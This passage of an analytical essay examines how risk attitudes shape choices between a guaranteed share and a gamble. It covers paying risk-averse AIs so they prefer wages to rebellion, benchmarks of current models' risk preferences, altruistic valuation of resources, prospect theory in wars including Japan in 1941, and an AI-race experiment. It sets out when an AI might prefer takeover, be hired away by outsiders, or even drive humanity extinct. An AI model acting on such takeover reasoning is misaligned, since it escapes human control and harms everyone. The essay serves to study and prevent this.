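The AI's α does not have to match the target exactly. With an α ten thousand times smaller, the AI would be nearly risk-neutral about a thousand dollars, but an offer of about $3.94 million would still prevent a rebellion. But an AI that is too risk-averse, and so almost satisfied with $10, would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

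Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes the related proposal that developers should satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so is cheap and the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously. But an AI may have mixed preferences, and satisfying a cheap one may leave an expensive one untouched. Thornley and MacAskill reject paying AIs in "points" for the same reason, since an AI might be content with its points and still want as many paperclips as possible. They hope that training an AI to be cautious with real resources would shape all its goals, because almost any goal requires resources.

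### Objections to risk-averse AIs

Wages might help an AI prepare a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill reply that ten cents a day would add little to the power of AIs that already run companies and advise governments, and that risk-averse AIs would avoid the risky investments needed to build a fortune. Their reply is convincing at ten cents a day, but the less risk-averse AI would need $1,000 a day. A million copies would then earn $365 billion a year, although their work would probably be worth much more.

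An outsider might also try to hire the AI away. If the AI sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer, it will refuse a 50% chance of the whole universe from anyone else. But if the AI trusted an outsider more than its developer to pay, that outsider could hire it away for a few hundred dollars.

A fear of terrible outcomes could be more dangerous. An AI that cared about human welfare and had this utility function might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly if it also slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. Thornley and MacAskill even consider that the AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. They argue that paying the AI reduces the problem, because it could use the money to soften a catastrophe. If it has more than a 90% chance of managing this, it would follow instructions that raise the risk about tenfold. They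 concede that this is only a partial solution, and advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

A sophisticated AI might decide it is foolish to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference looks unwise, but it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody could exploit the AI through a series of trades. With this form of risk aversion, an AI that dislikes each of a set of independent gambles also dislikes taking them all together, which is not true of many other forms.

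None of these replies helps with an AI that is more certain of winning than of receiving its promised share. The proposal is meant for earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their goals or help make later systems safe.

### What current models choose

Developers could write risk aversion into the documents that describe an AI's intended character, or train the AI on hypothetical choices. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest offering AIs real gambles, rewarding choices that show the intended risk aversion, and letting them spend what they win. Because the correct choice is easy to calculate, risk aversion is easier to reward than honesty or obedience. It is much harder to establish whether the training would change what an AI does when it has a real chance to take over, since nobody can safely offer it that chance as a test.

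*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how current models choose without such training. In one test, models chose between a sure amount and a coin toss that paid either 50% or 150% of a given average. Bernoulli's bet has the same proportions, so a player with logarithmic utility would give up about 13% of the average for certainty. The last column gives the curvature each choice would imply if the prize were the model's entire wealth.

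| Model | Given up at an average of $10 | Given up at $10 million | Implied γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 8B | about 0 | within 4% of 0 | near 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | about 8% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% | 1.9 |
| Thornley and MacAskill's example (α = 0.01) | about 1% | 50% | far above 100 |

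The four frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise. Thornley and MacAskill want this, but none of the models is close to their target. The prizes were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they did not separate dislike of risk from the declining value of extra money. The models may just be imitating human caution about large sums.

Successive OpenAI models have moved towards risk neutrality in smaller gambles. For a coin toss between 20 tokens and nothing, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. They suspect that newer models are increasingly calculating the average payoff. Earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when the researchers asked them to reason first or showed them all the guaranteed amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. If so, we can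 infer little from this result about what a model would do with resources it could use.

The models usually became more cautious when told that tokens would bring them or another AI more computing power, bring a person money, or make an AI's future behaviour more helpful. Of 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount, though GPT-5.6 did not respond to this information at all. Claude Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, it chose to make 14% of its decisions without human review over a gamble that averaged 45%. It explained that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. An AI that reasons this way does not treat independence as something to accumulate, so its satisfaction with 14% is different from a rich person's satisfaction with a fortune.

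*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimates that models weigh losses 0.88 to 1.585 times as heavily as equal gains, compared with an average of nearly 2 in the human studies collected by Brown and colleagues. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that models rank in largely the same order of caution across tasks, which suggests that their attitudes to risk are fairly stable.

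Training can change these attitudes to some extent. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person descriptions of an agent with α at 0.01 and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always reading one. They left choices between two options with numerical probabilities out of the training and used them as a test. The two Gemma models behaved almost like models given the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format of the decisions, for example by hiding them inside a larger task, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked examples. For the Gemma models, training on worked examples did as well or better.

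The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This could weaken the deals the training is meant to make possible, because people cannot immediately judge some of the most valuable work, such as safety research. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for such work years later, and calculate that an offer worth $394 today would have to be about $633 if paid after five years. A more impatient AI would demand a larger sum, or might not value the promise enough to cooperate.

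## Moral views that value resources in proportion to their amount

An altruist can be risk-neutral about resources even if every person they want to help has sharply diminishing returns, because extra resources can support more people instead of making the same people richer.

Suppose a person with c units of resources has wellbeing w(c), which flattens as c rises. An altruist with X units who gives c to each person can support X/c people. Total wellbeing is then

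V(X) = (X/c) × w(c) = X × [w(c)/c].

The altruist should choose the c that makes w(c)/c, the wellbeing from each unit of resources, as large as possible. The best c is the same however large X is. Writing v for the wellbeing per unit at that level gives

V(X) = vX.

The flattening of w determines how much each person should get, but it doesn't make V flatten, because an altruist with more resources creates more lives at the same level instead of enriching existing ones.

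For example, Jones's utility function with a γ of 2 is w(c) = 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 at today's average American consumption of about $40,000 a year. Total wellbeing from resources X is highest when each person's c is 2/7, or about $11,400 a year, which gives each person a wellbeing of 3.5. The total is then 12.25X, so ten times the resources produce ten times the value. By contrast, increasing one average American's consumption tenfold would raise that person's wellbeing only from 6 to 6.9.

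The derivation assumes that creating a happy person is as good as adding the same wellbeing to people who already exist. Total utilitarians accept this, but others think we have moral reason to improve people's lives and none to create more happy people. On their view, extra resources can only benefit a fixed population, so each additional unit adds less value. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that a strict version of this view also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for future generations. The derivation also assumes that the best kind of life can be repeated without losing value, and that a life is worth the same however many others there are.

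### What a linear altruist would accept

Like any risk-neutral party, an altruist who values resources in proportion to their amount should accept a guaranteed share s only if it is at least about p, their chance of winning everything, however large the total becomes. For example, an altruist with a 60% chance of winning should accept only a guaranteed share of about 60% or more.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how much a total utilitarian might value the resources of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling it would lose about 10^14 potential lives. If minds could run on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Because galaxies last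 for billions of years, reducing the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

His conclusion compares safety with delay, but comparing safety with a smaller share gives a different result. If a linear altruist could either take a safe half of the resources or enter a race they would win unless a disaster destroyed everything, they should accept up to a 50% risk of that disaster. The limit was about 7.5% for a party with logarithmic utility and a stakes ratio of 10,000. An altruist who would wait millions of years to make AI slightly safer might therefore still take a large risk to avoid sharing resources with a rival whose plans they considered worthless.

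Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, could gain far more from each unit of resources than people do. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster, and so fit more experience into each year. Their pleasures might be stronger too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave people more intense pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much.

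All of this increases v, the value of each unit, without bending the line, so the break-even probability stays the same.

Shulman and Bostrom also use super-beneficiaries to argue for compromise. If these minds received 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, a total utilitarian would get about 99.99% of the best possible outcome. They suggest that ordinary humans might regard the result as more than 90% as good as having everything. The 90% figure depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function. If γ is 2, a 0.01% share reaches 90% on the scale from losing to winning once R is about 100,000, but with logarithmic utility R would have to be 10^40.

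### Does value have a ceiling?

Most people reject one implication of linear value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's 2025 series Better Futures, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of happy, free people who live within the solar system. An altruist who values resources linearly would give it up for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, the gamble would seem around 10^17 times better.

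In the 1980s, the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed that each additional happy life adds less value as the population grows. In Ng's version, the value of a population is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of its size that levels off. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses a similar idea, in which there is a limit to how valuable wellbeing can be in total, even if the amount of wellbeing is unlimited. If humanity were alone in the universe and could come close to that limit, having half of all resources would be nearly as good as having all of them.

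Other civilisations could change this. Suppose the value of total wellbeing T is T/(T + K) and humanity could add 100K. In an otherwise empty universe, p* for a half share is 0.99. It falls to 0.52 if the rest of the universe already holds ten times as much wellbeing as humanity could add, and to 0.50 if it holds a thousand times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the universe is probably so large that anyone who puts a limit on its total value should act almost as if value were linear. Ng's version gives a similar result, because new lives that are happier than average raise the average of a vast population roughly in proportion to their number.

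However, the argument doesn't work for every curve with a ceiling. It requires humanity's contribution to be small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and a large universe doesn't guarantee that. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as an example of a bounded function. It approaches its ceiling exponentially, so it bends just as sharply over a given distance wherever one starts. If humanity could add 100 times the distance over which it bends, p* for a half share would be almost exactly 1 with any number of aliens. But in a crowded universe, everything humanity could do would then be worth almost nothing, so an altruist who gave linear value any credence might follow that view instead, because they would have much more to gain if it were true.

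Forethought also finds it absurd that the happiness of ancient societies or distant aliens should affect what is best today. An altruist could avoid this implication by applying the limit to the difference humanity makes rather than to the value of the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option if it has at least as high a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels.

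Suppose the rest of the world will contain 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. One option adds 5 for certain, making the total 5 or 15. Another adds 16 if the rest contains 0 and nothing if it contains 10, making the total 16 or 10. The second option's worst and best totals are both higher than the first's. An altruist who values their own contribution at its square root will still choose the first option, because its expected value is 2.24 and the second's is 2.

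Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that preferences like this cannot come from pure benevolence. A benevolent person wants the world to be better, whoever improves it. They describe a passer-by who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before a better-placed rescuer can, because she wants to be the one who saves the child. Caution about one's own contribution can also be self-defeating when many people share it. If a thousand altruists each chose a certain 5 units of good over an independent coin toss between 16 and nothing, together they would do 5,000 units of good instead of about 8,000. A government might accept a guaranteed share to be sure of achieving something for its own values, which could be a good reason to settle but not an impartial one.

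A limit on the value of good things also leaves open how to count bad ones. One method adds up the good and the bad separately, limits each total, and then combines them. If one happy star system provides more than half of the maximum value, and bad things count equally, a single star system of suffering among 10^22 would cancel more than half the value of everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that this view is very demanding, and that only a narrow and implausible group of moral views would count a wide range of futures as nearly ideal.

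A demanding view can still favour a settlement if the altruist cares little about the size of their share and a great deal about what the rival does with the rest. Suppose the altruist's share brings them almost to the upper limit, worth 1, but the rival will create suffering worth −0.5 if it gets any share. The settlement is worth 0.5, victory 1 and defeat −0.5, so p* is 0.67. If the settlement banned the suffering, p* would rise to nearly 1. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that people who mainly want to reduce suffering could benefit from bargaining with others instead of continuing to fight for everything.

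### Uncertainty, caution and tiny chances

An altruist might be unsure whether value is linear in resources. Suppose they give equal credence to a linear view, on which a half share is worth 0.5, and a bounded view, on which it is worth 0.99. If both views value winning everything at 1 and losing at 0, the half share is worth 0.745 on average. Gambling is then better only if the chance of winning is above 74.5%, so an altruist with a 70% chance should take the guaranteed half.

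*No Easy Eutopia* gives a reason to doubt the choice to set both views to the same scale. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best possible outcome always counts as 1, this discovery would have cut the linear view's weight in everyday decisions to less than a billionth of what it was. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that absurd. If the gap between winning and losing instead counts for ten times as much on the linear view, p* falls from 0.745 to 0.54.

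They also compare a cautious plan, which has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70% chance of a near-ideal future but a 10% chance of a dystopia. Giving every view the same gap in value between extinction and the best future strongly favours the cautious plan. Giving every view the same spread of value across possible outcomes makes the two plans nearly equal. A third method, which compares the views in pairs, favours the ambitious plan. But giving more weight to views with higher stakes has no obvious stopping point. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that someone who gives more weight to a view on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than most should also consider views on which they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. The view with the most extreme stakes could then determine the whole decision. Moral uncertainty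 can therefore make an altruist more willing to settle, but how much more depends on the method used to compare the views, and there is no agreed method.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted choice allows for caution even when value is linear. It values a gamble at its worst outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of winning and the function r can give that chance less weight than p itself. A cautious decision-maker might use r(p) = p². If the loser gets nothing and value is linear, an altruist with an 80% chance of winning should then accept as little as a guaranteed 64% of the total, and p* for a half share is √0.5, or 0.71. Square-root utility gives the same figures, but here the altruist values every life equally. As with linear value, further growth would not raise p*. Buchak's theory gives up one of the axioms of expected utility,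 and critics argue that people who follow it can make plans they will later want to abandon.

This caution, unlike the desire to make a difference, can apply to the total value of the world. It resembles the attitude of the person in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example who enjoys every cup of coffee equally but will not risk a guaranteed minimum. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent may be cautious on behalf of everyone.

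Paradoxes of tiny probabilities are a problem for both sides. Suppose someone has a guaranteed good outcome and can repeatedly double the prize by reducing the chance of getting it by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks attractive. After 688 trades, the prize is vast but the chance of winning it is below one in a thousand, and further trades can make it as small as one likes. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2024 that every theory must do one of three unwelcome things: give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something big enough, refuse some enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

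An altruist who wants to avoid chasing tiny chances can put a ceiling on value, but the ceiling could be far above anything the reachable universe can provide. They would then refuse the most extreme bets but still value resources in space almost in proportion to their amount. The paradox is therefore a weak argument for accepting a guaranteed share. A theory can permit choosing a 60% chance of everything over a certain half without permitting bets on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

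### When a rival shares some of the altruist's values

An impartial altruist doesn't need to own resources for them to do good. Suppose a rival would produce a fraction k as much value from each unit as the altruist would. The settlement is then worth s + (1 − s)k, and a race without disasters is worth p + (1 − p)k. The race is better by (p − s)(1 − k), so the altruist should still race only if p is above s. But as k approaches 1, the gain from racing shrinks, and a smaller risk of disaster is enough to make racing a mistake.

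The table shows the highest risk of disaster that an altruist should accept in a race instead of taking a guaranteed half of the resources. A disaster here means an outcome that leaves nothing of value.

| Good the rival does with each unit, compared with the altruist | 60% chance of winning | 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 44% |
| Half as much | 6.3% | 21% |
| Nine-tenths as much | 1.0% | 4.0% |
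| 99% as much | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the Better Futures series, makes a similar argument against seeking power for oneself. If people's values never converge, someone with a billionth of all power who increased it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future by only about one part in a million of what they could achieve with total control. If many people, and perhaps aliens and AIs, would reach the same moral view after enough reflection, the future is already likely to be much better by that person's standards. The essay suggests that the same person could probably do more good by slightly improving humanity's chances of surviving and flourishing.

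This is a good argument for individuals, but it is much weaker for a leading power. If values never converge, a state with an even chance of controlling everything could gain or lose half of all value, rather than a millionth. That is too much for the state to dismiss the possibility, so it has to consider how likely its rival is to share its values.

The same essay gives reasons for pessimism about that. Two people who both became classical utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, each might consider the other's plans almost worthless, so k could be close to zero even between people who seem to agree. According to the essay, agreement is more likely if something would lead very different beings to the same moral view, such as much stronger arguments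 on one side.

It may also be that few people with linear values are altruists. Some might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. The essay's guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, only about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be. Wealth doesn't seem to make people altruists either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

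### Insurance between linear and concave parties

Differences in values can make a bargain easier. If most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, total utilitarians could use the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. But two groups with linear values gain from trading only if the same resources can serve both goals, as when one wants blissful minds, the other wants wise ones, and they create minds that are both.

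People can also gain from trade when their attitudes to risk differ. In a paper for Forethought, Moorhouse imagines that Annie and Bob will each own half of the world's resources, which are equally likely to total 200 units or 20. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is 200, and that Annie will give Bob 8 if it is 20.

| | Total of 200 | Total of 20 | Certainty equivalent |
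|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Bob's average falls from 55 to 44, but he is better off because he has nearly twice as much in the poorer world, where each unit matters most to him. Annie gains the 11 units he loses on average in return for insuring him, as the rich merchant insured the poor one in Bernoulli's example. If Annie bargained as hard as possible, Bob would keep 50 or 20 units, which he values no more than his original position, and her average would rise to 75. If Bob bargained as hard as possible, he would have 90 or 20, which is worth 42.4 to him, and Annie would still average 55.

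The bargain suits an altruist with linear values, who loses little by having fewer resources if the total stays small, provided they have more if it becomes vast. Annie must accept having only 2 of 20 units if growth disappoints, which could be unwise if she needed resources to protect herself.

Moorhouse also describes a deal that depends on which moral view turns out to be correct. Ava and Ben each own 50 units and think there is a 10% chance that a total view of value will prove correct. Ava thinks each unit will do 100 times as much good if it does, while Ben values his units equally either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if the total view proves correct, in return for 6 of hers if it does not. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and her expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040. An altruist who is unsure whether value is linear can therefore trade to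 have more resources if it is.

Ava can't do much better than double her impact if Ben is her only trading partner, because he has no more to sell. In a large market of people who didn't share her priorities, she could multiply it by about nine. Two great powers, like Ava and Ben, have only each other to trade with, so a deal of this kind could improve a settlement between them without greatly changing how much either could achieve.

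The timing of a bargain can also affect how much the other side must offer someone with linear values. Many people want a comfortable life first and would spend on grander projects only after that. *Convergence and Compromise* points out that if these people bargained now, a comfortable life might give them most of what they wanted. Once they were rich, they would have only the projects left to bargain for and would be much harder to satisfy.

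## How states and leaders treat risk in wars and crises

The break-even calculation ranks outcomes by how much a party would end up owning. But people often judge an outcome against what they already have or expect, so the same share of the world can seem like a gain to one leader and a loss to another. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory (1979) around this habit.

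In prospect theory, people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Their sensitivity diminishes in both directions, so the second $100 gained or lost matters less than the first. Most people would therefore take a sure $100 over a coin toss for $200 or nothing, but would toss a coin between losing $200 and losing nothing rather than accept a sure loss of $100. They are risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. As McDermott (1998) puts it in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, "desperate people do desperate things". The theory also includes loss aversion, meaning that losses weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains.

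### One settlement, three reference points

In Moorhouse's example, two great powers each hold 10 units today, and a race would leave the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Suppose a power values a gain at the square root of its size, and a loss at minus twice the square root of its size. For two guaranteed shares, the table shows the chance of winning at which the power would value racing and taking the share equally, depending on the reference point from which it measures gains and losses.

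| Reference point | How half of the total looks | p* for half | p* for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's holding (10) | A gain of 4,990 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| An equal share (5,000) | No change | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Complete victory (10,000) | A loss of 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

A power with an even chance of winning would settle for half if it judged outcomes against what it holds today, but would race if it already thought of victory as its own. Loss aversion makes no difference in the bottom row, because every outcome except victory is a loss, and doubling all the losses doesn't change which choice is better. In the middle row, it makes settling more attractive. Without it, p* for half would be only 0.50.

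If a party's sensitivity to gains and losses fades faster as they grow, the case for settling is stronger when the party sees the outcomes as gains and weaker when it sees them as losses. If the power valued gains and losses by their fourth root instead of their square root, and the total were very large, p* for half would be about 0.84 measured from today's holding and 0.16 measured from complete victory. Growth in the total can't make the power favor settling when it measures from complete victory, because the loss from accepting half grows too.

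Prospect theory doesn't predict which reference point a leader will adopt. That depends on how the leader frames the decision, which historians usually have to infer from what the leader said or did. If historians can choose the reference point afterwards, they can make the theory fit almost any decision, so the historical evidence has to be interpreted with some care.

### Great powers and presidents

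Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992), in *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, studied when great powers started militarised disputes with their rivals between 1816 and 1975. They used probit analysis, which estimates how different factors change the probability that an event happens. The results supported their central hypothesis that the effect of uncertainty in the international system depends on how willing leaders are to take risks. Arms races, shifts in the balance of power and the rival's record of disputes also affected the probability of a dispute, but nuclear weapons had no systematic effect.

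*Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (Huth, Bennett and Gelpi, 1995) covers nine powers, including Britain, Russia, the United States, Japan and China. It measures risk attitudes using prospect theory's findings, so its result suggests that the theory helps to explain disputes but doesn't independently measure how leaders felt about risk. A militarised dispute is also a much smaller gamble than a race for control of everything.

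The best-known critic of this literature is Barry O'Neill, a game theorist who studies international conflict. In *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998), he points out that Huth and his co-authors call a state risk-averse if it avoids choices whose probabilities are unclear, which is a dislike of ambiguity rather than risk. Someone can dislike unknown odds and still enjoy a gamble at known ones, and several experiments have found no correlation between the two attitudes.

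Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, found that democracies were more risk-averse whatever their strategic situation, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks than stable democracies. Their risk indicator came from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. In his revised theory of war, as O'Neill describes it, a state scores as cautious if its policies leave other states with little to gain by attacking it. But a state may be in that position because of good luck, or because the safe policy was also the best on other grounds. Democracies might therefore score as cautious because they had better allies.

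Case studies examine leaders' thinking more closely. McDermott studied four cases from American foreign policy: President Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, his earlier decisions about admitting the exiled Shah, and President Eisenhower's handling of the U-2 spy-plane crisis and of Suez. She argues that the situation explains risk-taking better than the leader's personality does, so the same president can act cautiously when things are going well and boldly when they are going badly. Eisenhower kept American forces out of Suez in 1956, which she treats as a cautious choice, but later took the risk of lying about the U-2 flights.

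She looked for cases that ordinary explanations handle badly because she thought they would reveal the most about risk. They are therefore unsuitable for estimating how often leaders gamble to avoid losses. O'Neill notices a related bias in the literature. Authors often cite failed decisions, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, as examples of risk-seeking, but seldom cite Kennedy's naval blockade during the missile crisis, which succeeded. Counting only failures as gambles would make leaders look more reckless than they were.

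Jack Levy, the political scientist who did most to bring prospect theory into the study of war, argued in 1992 that leaders who have lost territory, reputation or domestic support tend to take "excessive risks" to recover them, meaning more risk than a calculation of expected value would justify. O'Neill replies that nobody has shown how to combine territory, reputation and support into a single expected value, so there is nothing to compare the risks with. Levy also had doubts, mainly because laboratory subjects choose between options with clear values and probabilities, and national leaders rarely do.

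### Risk aversion without money

O'Neill's main objection is that calling utility concave makes sense only if one can tell when two increases in the thing being valued are equal. Measurement theorists call a measure that allows this an interval scale. Money, territory and the number of lives lost have such a scale, but "winning a war" does not. Bueno de Mesquita's early work placed defeat, peace and victory at equal distances on a line and inferred a state's risk attitude from the shape of the utility curve through them. Splitting defeat into mild and severe versions would move the points and could change the state's classification from cautious to reckless.

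Even when good units exist, the choice between them can determine whether a person counts as risk-averse or risk-seeking. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years and values an annual interest rate i at i^1.5. She values an equal chance of 10% or 30% as much as a sure 21.3%. That is above the average rate of 20%, so she is risk-seeking when outcomes are measured in interest rates. In dollars, the two outcomes are about $25,900 and $137,900, which average $81,900. A sure 21.3% would give her about $68,700, which is less than that average, so she is risk-averse when outcomes are measured in dollars.

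This objection doesn't affect the break-even formula, which contains only the utilities of three outcomes and doesn't depend on the unit used to describe them. The curvature γ does depend on the unit, which is another reason not to apply figures from household income directly to a government. To avoid the problem, O'Neill proposes comparing two parties that face the same choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. The more risk-averse party requires a higher chance of winning before it will gamble. Comparing these required chances, or break-even probabilities, can show that Britain was bolder than the United States over Suez without implying that Britain liked risk.

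He also suggests a test for goals that no single unit can measure. Offer someone either an even chance of both a car and a boat or neither, or an even chance of only the car or only the boat. Each item has a 50% chance of arriving either way, so a preference for the second option shows caution. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed that the utility of two good things together is

u(x and y) = u(x) + u(y) − u(x)u(y)/C,

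where C is a positive constant. If C is 10 and each item is worth 6, both together are worth 8.4. An even chance of both or neither is then worth 4.2 to an expected-utility maximiser, compared with 6 for exactly one. For bad things, the last term becomes positive and has its own constant, and the preference reverses. Luce's rule therefore reproduces prospect theory's pattern of caution about gains and boldness about losses without needing anything like money.

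The test shows how a settlement that makes a state rich could still fail. A state that gets wealth but not security may expect its rival to take the wealth away. If wealth and security are each worth little without the other, the state would rather have a 50% chance of getting both, and otherwise get neither, than be certain of getting only one. This holds no matter how quickly its marginal utility from wealth diminishes.

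O'Neill's second objection is that anyone who maximises expected utility picks whichever option has more of it, and sometimes that is the risky one. He describes an examination question in which a risk-averse person must choose between a sure outcome with a utility of 100 and a coin toss with an expected utility of 100. Students often answer that the person will take the sure outcome, but the person is indifferent, because the utilities already include the dislike of risk. Two equally cautious governments can make opposite choices at the same odds if one cares far more about the prize.

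### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is a good test of these explanations, because Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets and cut off the supply. Japan had roughly two years of oil in reserve. American steel output was more than ten times Japan's.

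At the end of July, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that he wasn't sure Japan could win at all. In September he compared the country to a patient who would slowly weaken without an operation and might die during one. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet and planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, expected success for six months or a year and had no confidence in what would follow. Japan planned to seize the oil of South-East Asia and fortify a ring of islands, hoping that a German victory in Europe and American weariness would lead to a negotiated peace.

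A settlement with the United States meant withdrawing from Indochina and China. In October, Hideki Tojo, then the army minister, told the cabinet that leaving China would throw away the results of four years of war and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. Tojo compared the American terms with the empire Japan already held and the one it was fighting to complete. By that comparison, a settlement was a certain loss and war offered a chance of avoiding it. Prospect theory predicts that people tend to take the gamble when faced with such a choice.

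But ordinary expected utility predicts it too. If Japan's leaders assigned a utility of 0 to defeat, 0.1 to the American terms and 1 to success, they should have fought with any chance of success above 10%. They might have disliked risk as much as anyone and still thought a settlement was almost as bad as defeat. The historical record can't easily separate the two explanations, because that would require knowing how the same leaders would have chosen between the same outcomes if they had begun with a smaller empire.

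Japan's leaders also doubted that any settlement would last. Nagano compared Japan to a patient who would decline without an operation, because a navy short of oil would lose its power to resist later demands. On this view, Japan could either fight soon or become unable to fight, so it had no guaranteed share to choose.

The same reasoning could affect a state that is losing an AI race, since its chance of winning falls while it negotiates. But the Americans asked Japan to give up land it already held, whereas half of a thousandfold expansion would leave every party far richer than it is now. Such an offer would resemble the one Japan faced only to a government that had come to count on winning, or one that expected its share to leave it defenceless. Japan's leaders also seem to have given too little thought to what defeat would mean. The country lost its whole overseas empire and more than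 two million lives, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that a settlement would have been nearly as bad. Leaders can also make the separate mistake of misjudging their chances of winning.

### An AI race with small prizes

Few historical cases are comparable, so researchers have begun to simulate AI races in experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each person running a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. After five rounds, each further round had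 a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept their small earnings from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

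Before the race, each participant took a standard test of attitude to risk, choosing one of six options that ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. If the people who liked gambles were also the ones who raced, this choice should have predicted who chose Unsafe.

Choosing a riskier toss did not predict choosing Unsafe. Each step towards the riskier tosses lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by less than 3%. Even at the upper end of the 95% range implied by one of the main models, moving from the safest toss to the riskiest would raise the odds by only about a fifth. A single choice is a rough measure of a person's attitude to risk, so the study could have missed a modest relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

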